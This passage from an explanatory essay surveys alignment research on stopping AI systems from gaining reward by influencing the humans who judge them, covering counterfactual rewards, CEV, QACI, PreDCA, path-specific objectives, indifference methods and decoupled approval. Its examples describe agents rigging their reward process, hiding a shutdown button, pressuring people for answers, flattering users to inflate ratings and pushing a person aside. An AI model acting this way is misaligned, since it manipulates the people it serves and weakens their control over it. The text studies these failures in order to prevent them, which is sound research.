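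The robot can still misjudge guests' ages. Half the guests are adults, appearance indicates age correctly two times out of three, and a check subtracts as much reward as a correctly served drink adds. The robot therefore judges by appearance and serves about a third of the guests who are under 18. The new target removes the robot's reason to falsify wristbands but doesn't make better information worth the lost reward.

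### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of the career example on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money gives a reward of 10 under R_B and the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, while each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by entering their square, and the first answer settles its reward function. If it asks neither parent, it gives each reward function a weight of one half.

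The researchers compared a standard agent, which uses this process directly, with a counterfactual agent, whose reference policy is to go east three times. This policy takes the agent to the mother and then into a wall, which ends the episode, so the counterfactual agent's target is whatever the mother would say. They trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the policies they learned.

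| What the agents know about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, both agents know in advance that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent can't give R_B its full weight until it has heard the answer, so it walks to the mother and back to ask her, taking five moves instead of one.

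When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. An answer would commit it to R_D, which offers it little reward. If it takes the money without asking, it can count half of the money's value, for a total of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under R_D, the reward function both parents would have given it, the money is worth nothing and the agent scores −0.1.

The third set-up shows how an unriggable but influenceable process can lower an agent's true score. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects to score 5.2. It does average 5.2 when the parents agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

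The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct, so a successfully trained counterfactual agent was bound to do at least as well as the others by that measure. If the father's answer were correct instead, the ranking in the third set-up would reverse. The standard agent would average 5.2, and the agent that consults the mother would average (5.0 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25. The other two failures don't depend on this definition. The unnecessary walk wastes 0.4 under either reward function, and the agent that avoids asking goes against both parents. The experiment is good evidence that agents with riggable goals ask pointless questions and avoid useful ones, but it doesn't show which parent to trust.

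### Rocks and diamonds again

Everitt and colleagues apply the same construction to their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks until the user corrects them. Under their reference policy, the agent goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has explored the grid can predict that the user would then have changed the settings to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by changing the settings itself, since that wouldn't affect what the user would have done under the reference policy.

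Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, this agent can plan for a correction. When it is unsure what the correction would be, it can prepare for several possibilities, which may make it more careful about side effects.

In another version of the grid, the agent can get feedback from an expert or from a fool who approves of rocks and diamonds alike. The reference policy stays in the half of the grid where it can reach only the expert, so the fool's approval has no effect on the target. Designers don't have to tell the agent how much to trust each adviser. The agent only has to predict what the expert would say, which it can learn from experience.

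### Choosing the reference policy

This example also shows how much depends on the designers. They kept the fool out of the target by choosing a route that avoided him. They could do this only because they already knew who the fool was. In the career grid, going east makes the mother the authority, while going west would give that role to the father.

A seemingly neutral reference policy, such as doing nothing, doesn't always produce a judgement. Suppose the reference policy in the career grid is to walk straight into a wall. The agent would ask neither parent under that policy, so its target would be half R_B and half R_D in every world. It would then take the money even if it knew both parents would say "doctor". To learn anything from the parents, the agent needs a reference policy that asks one of them, and somebody has to decide which one and how.

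A defender can reply that designers make this decision once, in the open, before the AI has influenced anyone. Designers can also choose a reference policy with little power to manipulate. Everitt and colleagues suggest training one to reasonable but subhuman competence in a sealed simulation. This limits deliberate manipulation, but the policy can still influence people by asking a clumsy leading question. More recently, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for policies that achieve good results while rarely harming people compared with a reference action. Designers again choose the reference, either by specifying the action in advance or by taking it from a baseline policy. One of the paper's examples is school discipline that makes some pupils' results worse. Whether a punishment counts as harm depends on what the designers assume the school would have done instead.

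The phrase "if the AI had stayed off" is ambiguous, and different readings can give the AI different goals. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* distinguishes causal, evidential, closest-world and closest-model readings. Suppose that designers switch an AI on only if it passes a safety test, and it passes. On the causal reading, we imagine changing only the switch, so the note in the envelope comes from people who were satisfied with the test. On the evidential reading, we ask what is usually true when the AI is off. The AI has then probably failed its test, so the note comes from people who are alarmed about it.

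### How people would react to an AI that stays off

People may also behave strangely because the AI isn't running. *humans get different counterfactuals* considers designs where the switch-on signal fails with a tiny probability ε and the AI's target depends on what people would do after that failure. After such a failure, people might conclude that their whole understanding of the world was wrong and act erratically. Or they might switch the AI on again, in which case it would soon be running in the scenario that was meant to exclude it.

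The post proposes sending the signal through two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time and the second with probability ε, and people can't tell which gate blocked it. The AI's target depends only on what would happen if the second gate blocked the signal. If ε is one in a million, people who see the AI fail to start can be about 99.99% sure that the first gate was the cause. They therefore treat the failure as an ordinary one-in-a-hundred mishap, which they can plan for, and they can commit in advance to leaving the AI off.

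This deals with the surprise, provided that a blocked signal isn't dangerous in itself, but it does less about dependence. If a hospital has reorganised its work around an AI system, even well-prepared staff will give different judgements during an outage than they would have given if nobody had built the system.

### When the two worlds drift apart

An AI can predict the judgement people would have given without it only if the causes of people's judgements work in the same way with and without the AI, and it can learn how they work. Everitt and colleagues state this as a condition of their result. The condition is plausible in a case involving an envelope and a single hour. After an assistant has worked with someone for ten years, the person may have a different job and different friends partly because of the assistant, and little of what it observes will show what they would have wanted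 without it. The estimate can be difficult even over short periods. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post notes that a recommender would struggle to reconstruct a user's original opinions from past clicks alone.

One remedy is to actually follow the reference policy some of the time. Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal by Armstrong for question-answering systems, in which designers randomise whether anybody reads the answer. An answer that nobody reads can't influence the events it predicts, so designers can safely use it to score the system. Similarly, designers could keep the errand assistant quiet on a randomly chosen one in ten days and record what the user asks for on those days.

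Such records replace a hypothetical judgement with one that people actually gave, but they work best when the effects of influence fade quickly. If the user's taste for easy errands persists after nine days of prompting, the request on the tenth day still reflects that prompting. Designers who want to know how a person would have turned out after years without the AI would have to withhold it from some people for years, and would learn only about those people.

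### Corrections the AI may ignore

Suppose a household robot scratches the floor while moving furniture, and its owner tells it never to move furniture again. If the reference policy is to stand still, the robot would not have scratched the floor and the owner would not have given this instruction, so the robot may have no reason to obey it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the reference policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say their version is unsuitable when people want actual control over the agent.

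They offer an alternative for that purpose, which ties the reward to real events that the agent can't influence. At the concert, the robot's reward for drinks would depend only on the guests whom the human happened to check. Among these guests, it would gain a point for serving an adult and lose one for serving somebody under 18. Because the robot can't tell at the door whom the human will check, its best policy is to treat every guest as though they will be checked. The robot is then aiming at a judgement that somebody actually makes. But this works only if the robot can't affect the result of the check, so checking an identity card is more suitable than asking for a person's opinion of the robot.

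Everitt and colleagues also propose combining the counterfactual agent with the TI-ignoring one. The combined agent plans for future corrections as a counterfactual agent does, but it ignores the possibility that somebody will replace the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent the replacement. If the robot starts ignoring its owner, the owner can install a process that always outputs the current settings, and the robot will follow those from then on. This restores control only if the owner notices the problem and has access to the settings. It also gives up the counterfactual target when the owner most needs the robot to respond. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

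### Pressing people for answers

A counterfactual target, like any other constant, leaves the AI with a reason to find out what the target is. Everitt and colleagues warn that the AI might forcefully interrogate a user, or speed up its learning in other ways people would object to.

The career grid shows how the incentive depends on the stakes. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the counterfactual agent averages 5.0 if it asks the mother and 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 if it goes straight for the money. Asking therefore gains it 0.1 after movement penalties. If the mother stood one square further away, asking would yield 4.8, and the agent would take the money without asking. But if the stethoscope were also worth 10, asking would yield 9.5 and guessing 4.9. The agent would then give up as much as 4.6 points for an answer, and its reward would include no term for the mother's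 reluctance to give one.

Designers can add a penalty for bothering or coercing people. To choose its size, the designers need to know how much people mind, which is one of the things the AI was supposed to learn. A high penalty can also stop an AI from asking questions that people would happily have answered.

### Whether the world without the AI is a fair standard

Even if the AI predicts perfectly what people would have said without it, their judgement would still reflect the influence of advertisers, relatives and other AI systems. If a company runs a thousand copies of an assistant and each copy is designed to do what its user would want had that copy stayed off, the user's judgement still reflects the influence of the other 999. The company could instead use what users would want had it never released any of the copies, but those users may have no opinion on the matter, just as somebody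 who has never used an AI tutor can't say much about how it should teach.

The reference world also leaves out what people learn from the AI. If an assistant truthfully tells a patient that a medicine has a serious side effect, and the patient decides against taking it, the target is still the choice the patient would have made without that information. Designers can include some information in the reference policy, for example by having it read out a standard leaflet on each treatment. But the target then depends on what they decide to put in the leaflet.

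These objections have less force when the task is short and the person already knows what they want. In the errand example, the user's unprompted request only has to be their own. It need not be wise, and the assistant should not try to improve on it. What someone would have said without help is a weaker standard for a decision that will shape their life for years, because they might have given a different and perhaps better answer after an hour with good information.

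## Using a model of human deliberation as the fixed standard

An AI can aim at that better answer if its designers define the target as the conclusion a person would reach after a specified process of reflection. For the patient with the medicine, the target would be what they would choose after learning about the side effect and thinking it over. Once the designers specify the person and the process, the conclusion is a fixed fact that the AI can estimate but not change.

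### Coherent extrapolated volition

This idea is older than the Arbital entry. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI begin by working out the volition of humankind, which is what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together, so far as their wishes would then agree.

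The AI would start from a model of each person's mind and estimate how it would develop. Yudkowsky imagines giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. He wanted the designers to pose the problem so that approximating the answer is "a question of simple fact". If the AI talked Fred into wanting box A, the answer would not change, because what Fred says is only evidence about it.

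The extrapolation's answer is a constant only if it leaves out the AI's own later influence. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead for things that people would come to regret, but its actions would be among the main influences on what they came to value. He was still working out the order of the calculation to prevent an infinite recursion. If the extrapolation included the AI's influence, then in the earlier notation h0 would depend on outcome(p), and therefore on the policy.

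He applied a similar rule to the standards used within the extrapolation. Designers cannot define wisdom as whatever people would call wisdom if they were wiser, because that definition is circular. They can instead ask how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then use that definition in the next round of extrapolation.

### A human inside a mathematical definition

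Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write such a target as mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value, instead of a list of values. The construction has these steps:

1. Designers collect detailed data about one person, such as brain scans.
2. They define H as the simplest model that reproduces the data. The definition can call for a search through every possible model, because nobody has to carry it out.
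3. They define an environment T, in which H has a computer of unlimited power and as much time as H wants.
4. H deliberates in T and eventually writes down a goal.
5. The AI maximises the expected value of U, the score that this goal gives to what happens.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to calculate. The hope is that an AI could estimate U well enough to act on it.

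In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano describes H's output as a single number that the AI tries to control. The number can vary even if the expression H writes is constant, because the expression can refer to the real world, as in "the number of people cured of malaria". The AI can change the expression's value by curing people, but it cannot change which expression H writes, provided that H's deliberation does not depend on the AI. In the earlier formula, the expression is h0 and the number is u(outcome(p), h0).

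The AI cannot change H by persuading the person who was scanned, because the designers made the scan beforehand. But the designers have to write the scan data itself into the objective. If the objective refers to whatever a certain file contains, the AI can change H by editing the file.

H also cannot settle everything. One commenter argued that designers must understand from the start how the AI will use H's output, since the AI will act on it permanently, and doubted that a real number could express everything relevant. Christiano was more open to delegation, and says in *Indirect decision theory* that he is not yet convinced that people can't let an AI handle even decision theory, the study of how to choose given one's goals and beliefs.

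Christiano claimed that the construction was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

### Replacing a recorded question

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a real exchange instead of a person reconstructed from scans. Before the AI starts, a person receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The AI's objective refers to the answer this person would have saved if the question file had contained something else.

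Suppose the original file held a random string of letters. The objective could define a hypothetical version of the afternoon in which the file instead holds a request to describe how an AI should score possible futures. The same person opens the file, thinks about the request and saves a reply. Designers could also use one reply as the question for another hypothetical afternoon, so that many afternoons add up to a long deliberation. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists work on using QACI to implement coherent extrapolated volition or a "long reflection".

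*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines the replacement with a "carver" function, which splits a world w into the question q and everything else, x. It also supplies a function f that puts the two back together, so that f(q, x) = w. The calculation for a new question q′ runs as follows:

1. Form the altered world f(q′, x).
2. Work out how this world develops until the end of the interval.
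3. Extract the answer from the same place where the real answer appeared in the real world.

The AI therefore has to know the state of the world when the question arrived, where the two files were in it, and how the person would have reacted to q′. Anything it does to the person later cannot affect the answer. Unlike the hypothetical envelope, the target starts from a real exchange, although nobody ever wrote the answer to q′. Leake and Persson give a full mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believe it contains most of the critical details.

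### Finding the agents that came before the AI

In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", the AI works out who could have prevented its existence and serves what they wanted. This does not require a recorded exchange. The proposal uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an AI can reason about a universe that includes the AI. Kosoy discusses the theory at length in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022).

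Given a hypothesis about the universe, the theory identifies which programs are running in it. For this purpose, a human mind counts as a program. A further definition determines whether a program is an agent and, if so, which utility function it has. The AI then does the following:

1. Under each hypothesis, it finds its precursors. An agent is a precursor if there is some policy the agent could have followed under which the AI's code would never have run.
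2. It classifies the precursors as human, irrelevant (an animal, for example) or hostile, and discards any hypothesis with a hostile one.
3. It combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result.

In Hibbard's example of brain surgery, the precursor is the man as he was before the operation, so altering him doesn't change the target. Kosoy says that even taking people apart would leave the target unchanged, because it would not affect which programs were running before the AI was switched on. The AI also gains nothing by creating people who are easy to satisfy. Such people would exist only because of its actions, so they cannot be precursors.

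PreDCA shares this protection with the other proposals but involves no deliberation. The AI looks for goals the precursors already had, so it must infer their preferences from imperfect behaviour. Kosoy expects the utility function of an imperfect agent to be somewhat ambiguous, and suggests resolving the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a cautious rule. If a precursor holds a prejudice that they would abandon after some thought, none of the three steps removes it. PreDCA is therefore a snapshot of values from when the AI came into existence, and it carries the same risk of lock-in as other snapshots.

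### Whether the modelled person is accurate

A model that reproduces a person's brain scans may still behave differently from that person in situations the scans do not cover. Christiano's H is in an environment no human has experienced, possibly for centuries. One participant in the 2012 discussion expected H to behave chaotically, because it has to build its own surroundings and its early choices would affect later ones.

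Even rare errors add up over such a period. Suppose that on each simulated day the model has a 0.1% chance of departing from the real person in a way that changes the conclusion. The chance of no such departure is 0.999^365, or 69%, after one year and 2.6% after ten. Some of these errors might be harmless, and H might notice and correct others, but matching the person over a few hours of data is weak evidence that the model would match them over a century. QACI has an advantage if each interval is short and begins from the real person in familiar surroundings, but a long chain of intervals loses some of that advantage because every reply affects the next question.

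Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not need to predict each person's views accurately. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition after ideal reflection, and that could be enough to act on. The argument is plausible for a goal like preventing a plague, where errors about individuals would rarely change the overall result. It helps less on questions that divide people, and Yudkowsky accepted that too much unpredictability would defeat the proposal.

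He also worried that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person. Designers could forbid conscious simulations, but this might bias the results or make it impossible to extrapolate answers to some moral questions, including which simulations are conscious.

### Whether the deliberation would go well

An accurate model might still deliberate badly. A commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on one moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work. H could also create a community of colleagues by emulating itself or other people.

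Other commenters thought this made the problem worse, because someone with complete control over their surroundings could retreat into artificial pleasures and never finish. Another thought that building a productive community while keeping one's own values from drifting was far too hard for one person. Christiano acknowledged that H's values could drift however comfortable it was, because it would soon realise that it was in a hypothetical situation. He expected that in H's place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

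Yudkowsky had already rejected solitary reflection in 2004, writing that the extrapolation should not model decisions made "alone in a padded cell". He wanted the AI to also model people influencing one another, since that is part of how they grow up. But in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter who likes Christiano's design suggests that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely open, and that competition for status in their surroundings does much to determine those views. If so, designers who choose the environment T would also be choosing some of H's values.

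They also have to decide which influences count as reflection. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows the imagined person to hear more arguments only if the arguments are not "hacking my brain". A model of good deliberation therefore needs a definition of manipulation, which holding the human term constant had seemed to make unnecessary. If H's colleagues can talk H into anything, the result is not worth serving, even though it is constant.

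### Finding the human in the AI's own description of the world

An AI might describe the world as particles, or in terms nobody has thought of, and neither description would show which parts are people or files. QACI's version of this is the blob location problem. A function that finds the answer file in the real world may find something else in a slightly different world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* accepts that the great majority of attempts will return "garbage" and relies on the successful ones to outweigh the rest.

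As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 ways of splitting up the world. Twenty give the right answer, and the other 980 each give one of a million wrong answers at random. The right answer then gets 20 votes, while each wrong answer gets about 0.001 on average. But if 30 of the 980 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins by 30 votes to 20. The method therefore relies on the failures being unrelated, and adding more ways of splitting up the world doesn't guarantee that.

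In PreDCA, the AI may identify too many people as precursors. A user's great-grandmother qualifies, for example, because she could have prevented the AI from existing by having no children. To single out the user, Kosoy suggests looking for the precursor in closest causal contact with the AI. If the AI put random symbols on its screen, the user would see them almost at once, but a distant stranger would not.

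The definition can also miss the person who built the AI. If a hypothesis already implies that this person creates the AI, it contradicts the supposition that they didn't, and the calculation fails. Kosoy suggests considering slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave the AI's creation open. She acknowledges that the definition of a precursor might have major gaps, and that she has no concrete plan for the classifier that separates humans from hostile agents. Leake proposed QACI as an alternative partly because it was hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind whose goals people would want an AI to serve.

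### Influencing the deliberation from outside

The AI might influence H without affecting any living person. Suppose H predicts how the AI would act on each candidate goal before choosing one. H's choice then depends on the AI's policy, so the human term is h(p) again. An AI that understood this might adopt a policy that leads H to choose an easy goal. One commenter in the 2012 discussion called this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

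Another commenter replied that H should receive no input from the AI and should avoid simulating it, just as H should avoid running any other dangerous program. This keeps the term constant, but H then has to write a goal for an AI it cannot examine. Christiano preferred to leave H free to simulate the AI, so that H could watch it reason and reward it for replacing itself with a better design. That would give H detailed control, but it would also expose H to the AI's behaviour, and H's safety would depend on knowing how to study the AI without being swayed by it.

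An ideal AI with a truly fixed target has no reason to corrupt its own estimate of H's conclusion, because it would judge any plan to do so by its current beliefs about U, but other agents might have a reason to corrupt that estimate. If the AI considers every simple hypothesis about its observations, some of them will involve a powerful agent simulating its whole world. The simulator could arrange the evidence so that the AI mistakes the simulator for its creator and adopts the simulator's goals. Christiano raised a similar worry about simulators with perverse motives. The hostile precursors in PreDCA are mainly simulators of this kind.

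Kosoy has also conjectured that PreDCA might not need the filter. If the AI and its user share a universe, see what the other sees and start from compatible assumptions, they should reach compatible beliefs. The user would then also believe any false hypothesis that the AI believed, and the hypothesis would still identify the right user. A critic replied that a hypothesis could describe the user almost correctly, with a small error that changes the AI's actions. Kosoy hopes that a theorem will exclude such cases, but notes that it might have to assume that the AI and the user already have similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular.

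### When nobody can compute the answer

No computer could simulate H deliberating with unlimited computing power. Defenders of Christiano's proposal point out that the AI only needs to reason about the likely result, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes lie below a huge number without listing them. Christiano argued that if the AI can follow any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever people already suspect U would condemn, such as torture.

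A commenter tested this with a modified definition in which the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which nobody can recover it in practice. The definition then specifies a search for the data that matches the hash. H and U stay the same, but the AI can no longer learn from the formula alone that torture scores badly under U, so its good behaviour has to come from knowing where the formula came from. Christiano likewise held that the AI must recognise roughly what the definition is for, perhaps by watching people or asking them, but he was unsure whether particular designs would manage it.

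Until the AI has a good estimate of H's answer, living people have little protection. The AI cannot change the standard by manipulating their judgement, because H is the judge, but their lives are part of outcome(p), and the AI treats them well only if it expects H to approve. One participant feared that the AI would use up the universe's resources to calculate H's answer. Another thought that an AI able to take over the world would see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant worried more that an AI with realistic computing power would do nothing at all.

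If people's volition proves too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI in Yudkowsky's proposal is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acted irrevocably. These safeguards bring back a living person whose answer the AI might influence. Allowing only a yes or no limits what the AI could talk the judge into, but the AI would still gain from a yes, and Yudkowsky warned that setting up a Last Judge safely would not be trivial.

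PreDCA has no equivalent. Kosoy concedes that once the AI is confident it has identified its precursors, it will defer to its users only as far as their inferred utility function requires. She suggests adding a rule against catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance, and tools that let people inspect the AI's reasoning.

As of 2026, the case for all four proposals still consists of definitions, conjectures and arguments. Kosoy has continued to recruit researchers to the wider mathematical programme behind PreDCA. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* links to her February 2025 post gauging interest in a mentorship programme and to a January 2026 call for applicants.

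## Letting people change but removing the reward for changing them

The proposals so far give an AI a fixed standard to aim at. Designers can instead leave people's opinions, moods and wishes free to change, but give the AI no reward for changing them, so that designers don't have to decide what people should want. For example, the designers of a recommender could agree that it should not score higher for shifting its users' political opinions, even if they could hardly agree on which opinions users ought to hold.

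### Scoring an action as if the person had stayed the same

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* uses the word "delicate" for a part of the world that deliberate action can easily damage and for which designers struggle to write a reward. A person's political beliefs are one example. The method separates the delicate part, z, from everything else and trains the AI to maximise

E[u(outcome(p, z(p0)))]

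As before, p is the AI's policy and p0 is a reference policy. The formula nests one hypothetical inside another. The inner one, z(p0), is what the person would have been like if the AI had followed p0. The outer one is what would have happened if the AI had followed p but the person had still turned out as they would have under p0.

A counterfactual judgement, such as the note in the hypothetical envelope, replaces only the standard used to judge the AI's results. A path-specific objective also replaces the person in the events being judged with the person as they would be without the AI's influence. A simple example is the recommender that earns reward for clicks predicted from users' original opinions.

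In the paper's main example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives and is worth 1. If it takes the short path, the ice cream is still fresh and worth 10, but a person beside a river blocks the way. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short path. The person's position is the delicate part, so the objective scores every plan as though the person were still on the path.

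| Plan | Real reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Try the short path | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

An ordinary agent barges and collects 10, while a path-specific agent takes the long path because its score is calculated as if barging didn't open the short one. Designers could get the same behaviour here by subtracting 11 for barging, which would leave that plan with −1. But nobody knows the right penalty for making a user slightly more interested in politics, and a path-specific objective doesn't need one.

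The agent recalculates the score at each decision, starting from the person's current position. The researchers also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. If it barges by accident, it then takes the short path, since the person is already in the river. Its real reward averages 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each barge. The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent also gains nothing by helping the person out of the river.

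Designers can estimate z(p0) by simulating a trusted default policy, by applying a rule for how people usually change, or by using the person's present state. The paper interprets several earlier proposals as versions of this method. For instance, freezing a model of users' preferences uses the present state, and counterfactual rewards simulate a default policy. The objections to choosing a reference policy therefore apply here too.

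The score is hard to measure outside a simulator. A recommender's posts affect both today's clicks and tomorrow's tastes, but the objective concerns a world where the posts affect clicks as usual and leave tastes unchanged. No experiment can create that world, so over more than one step, designers need either extra assumptions about how the causes combine or a simulation where they can set each part by hand.

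### Change without a motive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* also tests how much influence remains once the incentive is gone. It simulates twenty recommender systems, which choose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and they visit more often after good recommendations. Every ten steps, the training procedure copies the best systems over the worst. A system that has made its users predictable scores well, so the procedure favours systems that do this. To remove this advantage, the paper chooses which systems to copy by scoring them against preferences they had not influenced, such as the users' original ones.

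Users' preferences then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted, because seeing any article raised interest in its topic. Even a system that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, and accurate systems changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

The method therefore protects people only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. They would not be stable if the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, also happens to radicalise them, because a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show that content. One such example would disprove stability, but nobody has a general way to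 prove it.

### Planning in an edited world

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning (2021) makes the substitution in the AI's model of the world. Designers edit the model, and the AI finds the best action in the edited world and performs it in the real one. In the ice-cream example, designers could delete the effect of barging, so that the person in the model never moves. The AI would then take the long path, as it does under a path-specific objective.

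The edit is easier to inspect than a nested hypothetical, but designers first have to find the part of the AI's model that represents the person. That is simple on a grid and much harder in a large neural network. Like path-specific objectives, counterfactual planning also leaves out what really happens to the protected person, so the agent has no reason to avoid harming them by accident.

### Compensating the AI for a change of instructions

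Indifference methods protect a particular human choice, such as whether to switch an AI off or give it a new task. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that should maximise one reward function, R, up to a certain time and another, R′, afterwards. At the switch, it receives a one-off correction:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most reward the agent could have expected by continuing with R, and V(R′) is what it now expects from R′. After the switch, its expected total is V(R′) + C = V*(R), the same as if the switch had not happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

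The same correction can apply to a switch that depends on a person. Suppose a household robot expects 10 points from cleaning and 2 from a quieter job that it does if its owner presses a button. The owner presses the button 30% of the time, but the robot can prevent this by hiding the button, though it loses 1 point for doing so.

| | Leave the button alone | Hide the button |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
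| Correction of 10 − 2 = 8 after a press | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (2 + 8) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot hides the button unless the correction is applied. The correction makes the owner's two choices worth the same to the robot, so hiding the button would only lose it a point.

A correction also works for the concert robot that hands out wristbands so that it can sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate that the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points per guest if it gives everyone a wristband and about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. A correction applied between the door and the bar cancels the expected reward from drinks. The robot's choice at the door then depends only on the penalties for wrong wristbands, which average 1/200 of a point per guest if everyone gets one and 1/300 if the robot is selective. The robot therefore becomes selective, even though this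 reduces its expected penalty by only 1/600 of a point per guest.

Indifference has several known failures. A robot that doesn't care whether its owner presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. If the button needed a new battery and replacing it lowered the robot's score by 0.1 points, the robot would expect 9.9 points after replacing it and 10 otherwise, so it would leave the old one in. Like the TI-ignoring agent, it may also waste effort, for instance by taking the kitchen apart for cleaning just before a likely interruption.

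The correction is also unstable, because Armstrong and O'Rourke find that the agent would lose no expected reward by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of V(R′), which gives the agent a small stake in the later reward. But this stake can give the agent a reason to influence people again. If the correction cancels only 95% of the household robot's 2 points, a press is worth 10.1 points in total instead of 10. The robot then gains by persuading its owner to press the button, as long as it loses less than 0.1 points in doing so.

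The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, analysed corrections of this kind for an agent with a shutdown button. None of the designs it examined met all of its requirements, which included that any new system the agent built should also shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise treat indifference as weaker than corrigibility, by which they mean actively helping people to improve the agent's goals.

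They also describe a way to make an agent act as if some event were impossible. The agent receives a constant reward whenever the event happens, so nothing it does can improve its score in that case, and it plans only for the case where the event doesn't happen. If the event is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds. This works only if the agent can't affect the event's probability. Otherwise it would make the event more likely whenever the constant was higher than the reward it could earn if the event didn't happen. An assistant that talks to its user every day can usually affect what the user chooses, so this method is a poor fit for most human decisions.

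### Asking about an action the AI did not take

People who rate an AI's behaviour after it has acted may already be under its influence. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by separating the action that affects the person from the action the person rates. At each step:

1. The AI draws two actions independently from its current policy.
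2. It carries out one of them.
3. The person rates the other, called the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The training procedure adjusts the probability of the query action according to the rating.

For example, suppose an assistant can either do its job, which the user would honestly rate 1, or flatter the user, which the user would honestly rate 0. Flattery puts the user in such a good mood that they add 10 to their next rating, whatever that rating is for. If the user rates the action the assistant has just taken, flattery earns 10 and doing the job earns 1, so the assistant learns to flatter.

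Now suppose the user rates a separate query and the assistant currently flatters half the time. The good mood raises half of all ratings by 10, whichever action the user is rating. Ratings for doing the job average 1 + 5 = 6 and ratings for flattery average 0 + 5 = 5. The difference is still 1, as it would be without the mood effect, so the assistant learns to do its job. Policy-gradient training shifts probability towards actions with better feedback. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in general, a distortion independent of the query does not affect the expected change in the policy under this kind of training.

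The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that flattery persuades the user that flattery is good service, so it adds 10 only to ratings of flattery. With the same half-and-half policy, ratings average 5 for queries about flattery and 1 for queries about the job, so the assistant learns to flatter. Uesato and colleagues' motivating example is a personal assistant that makes its user more inclined to give high ratings, or that gives the user preferences simple enough to satisfy easily. Decoupling deals with the first change but not necessarily the second, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic distortions.

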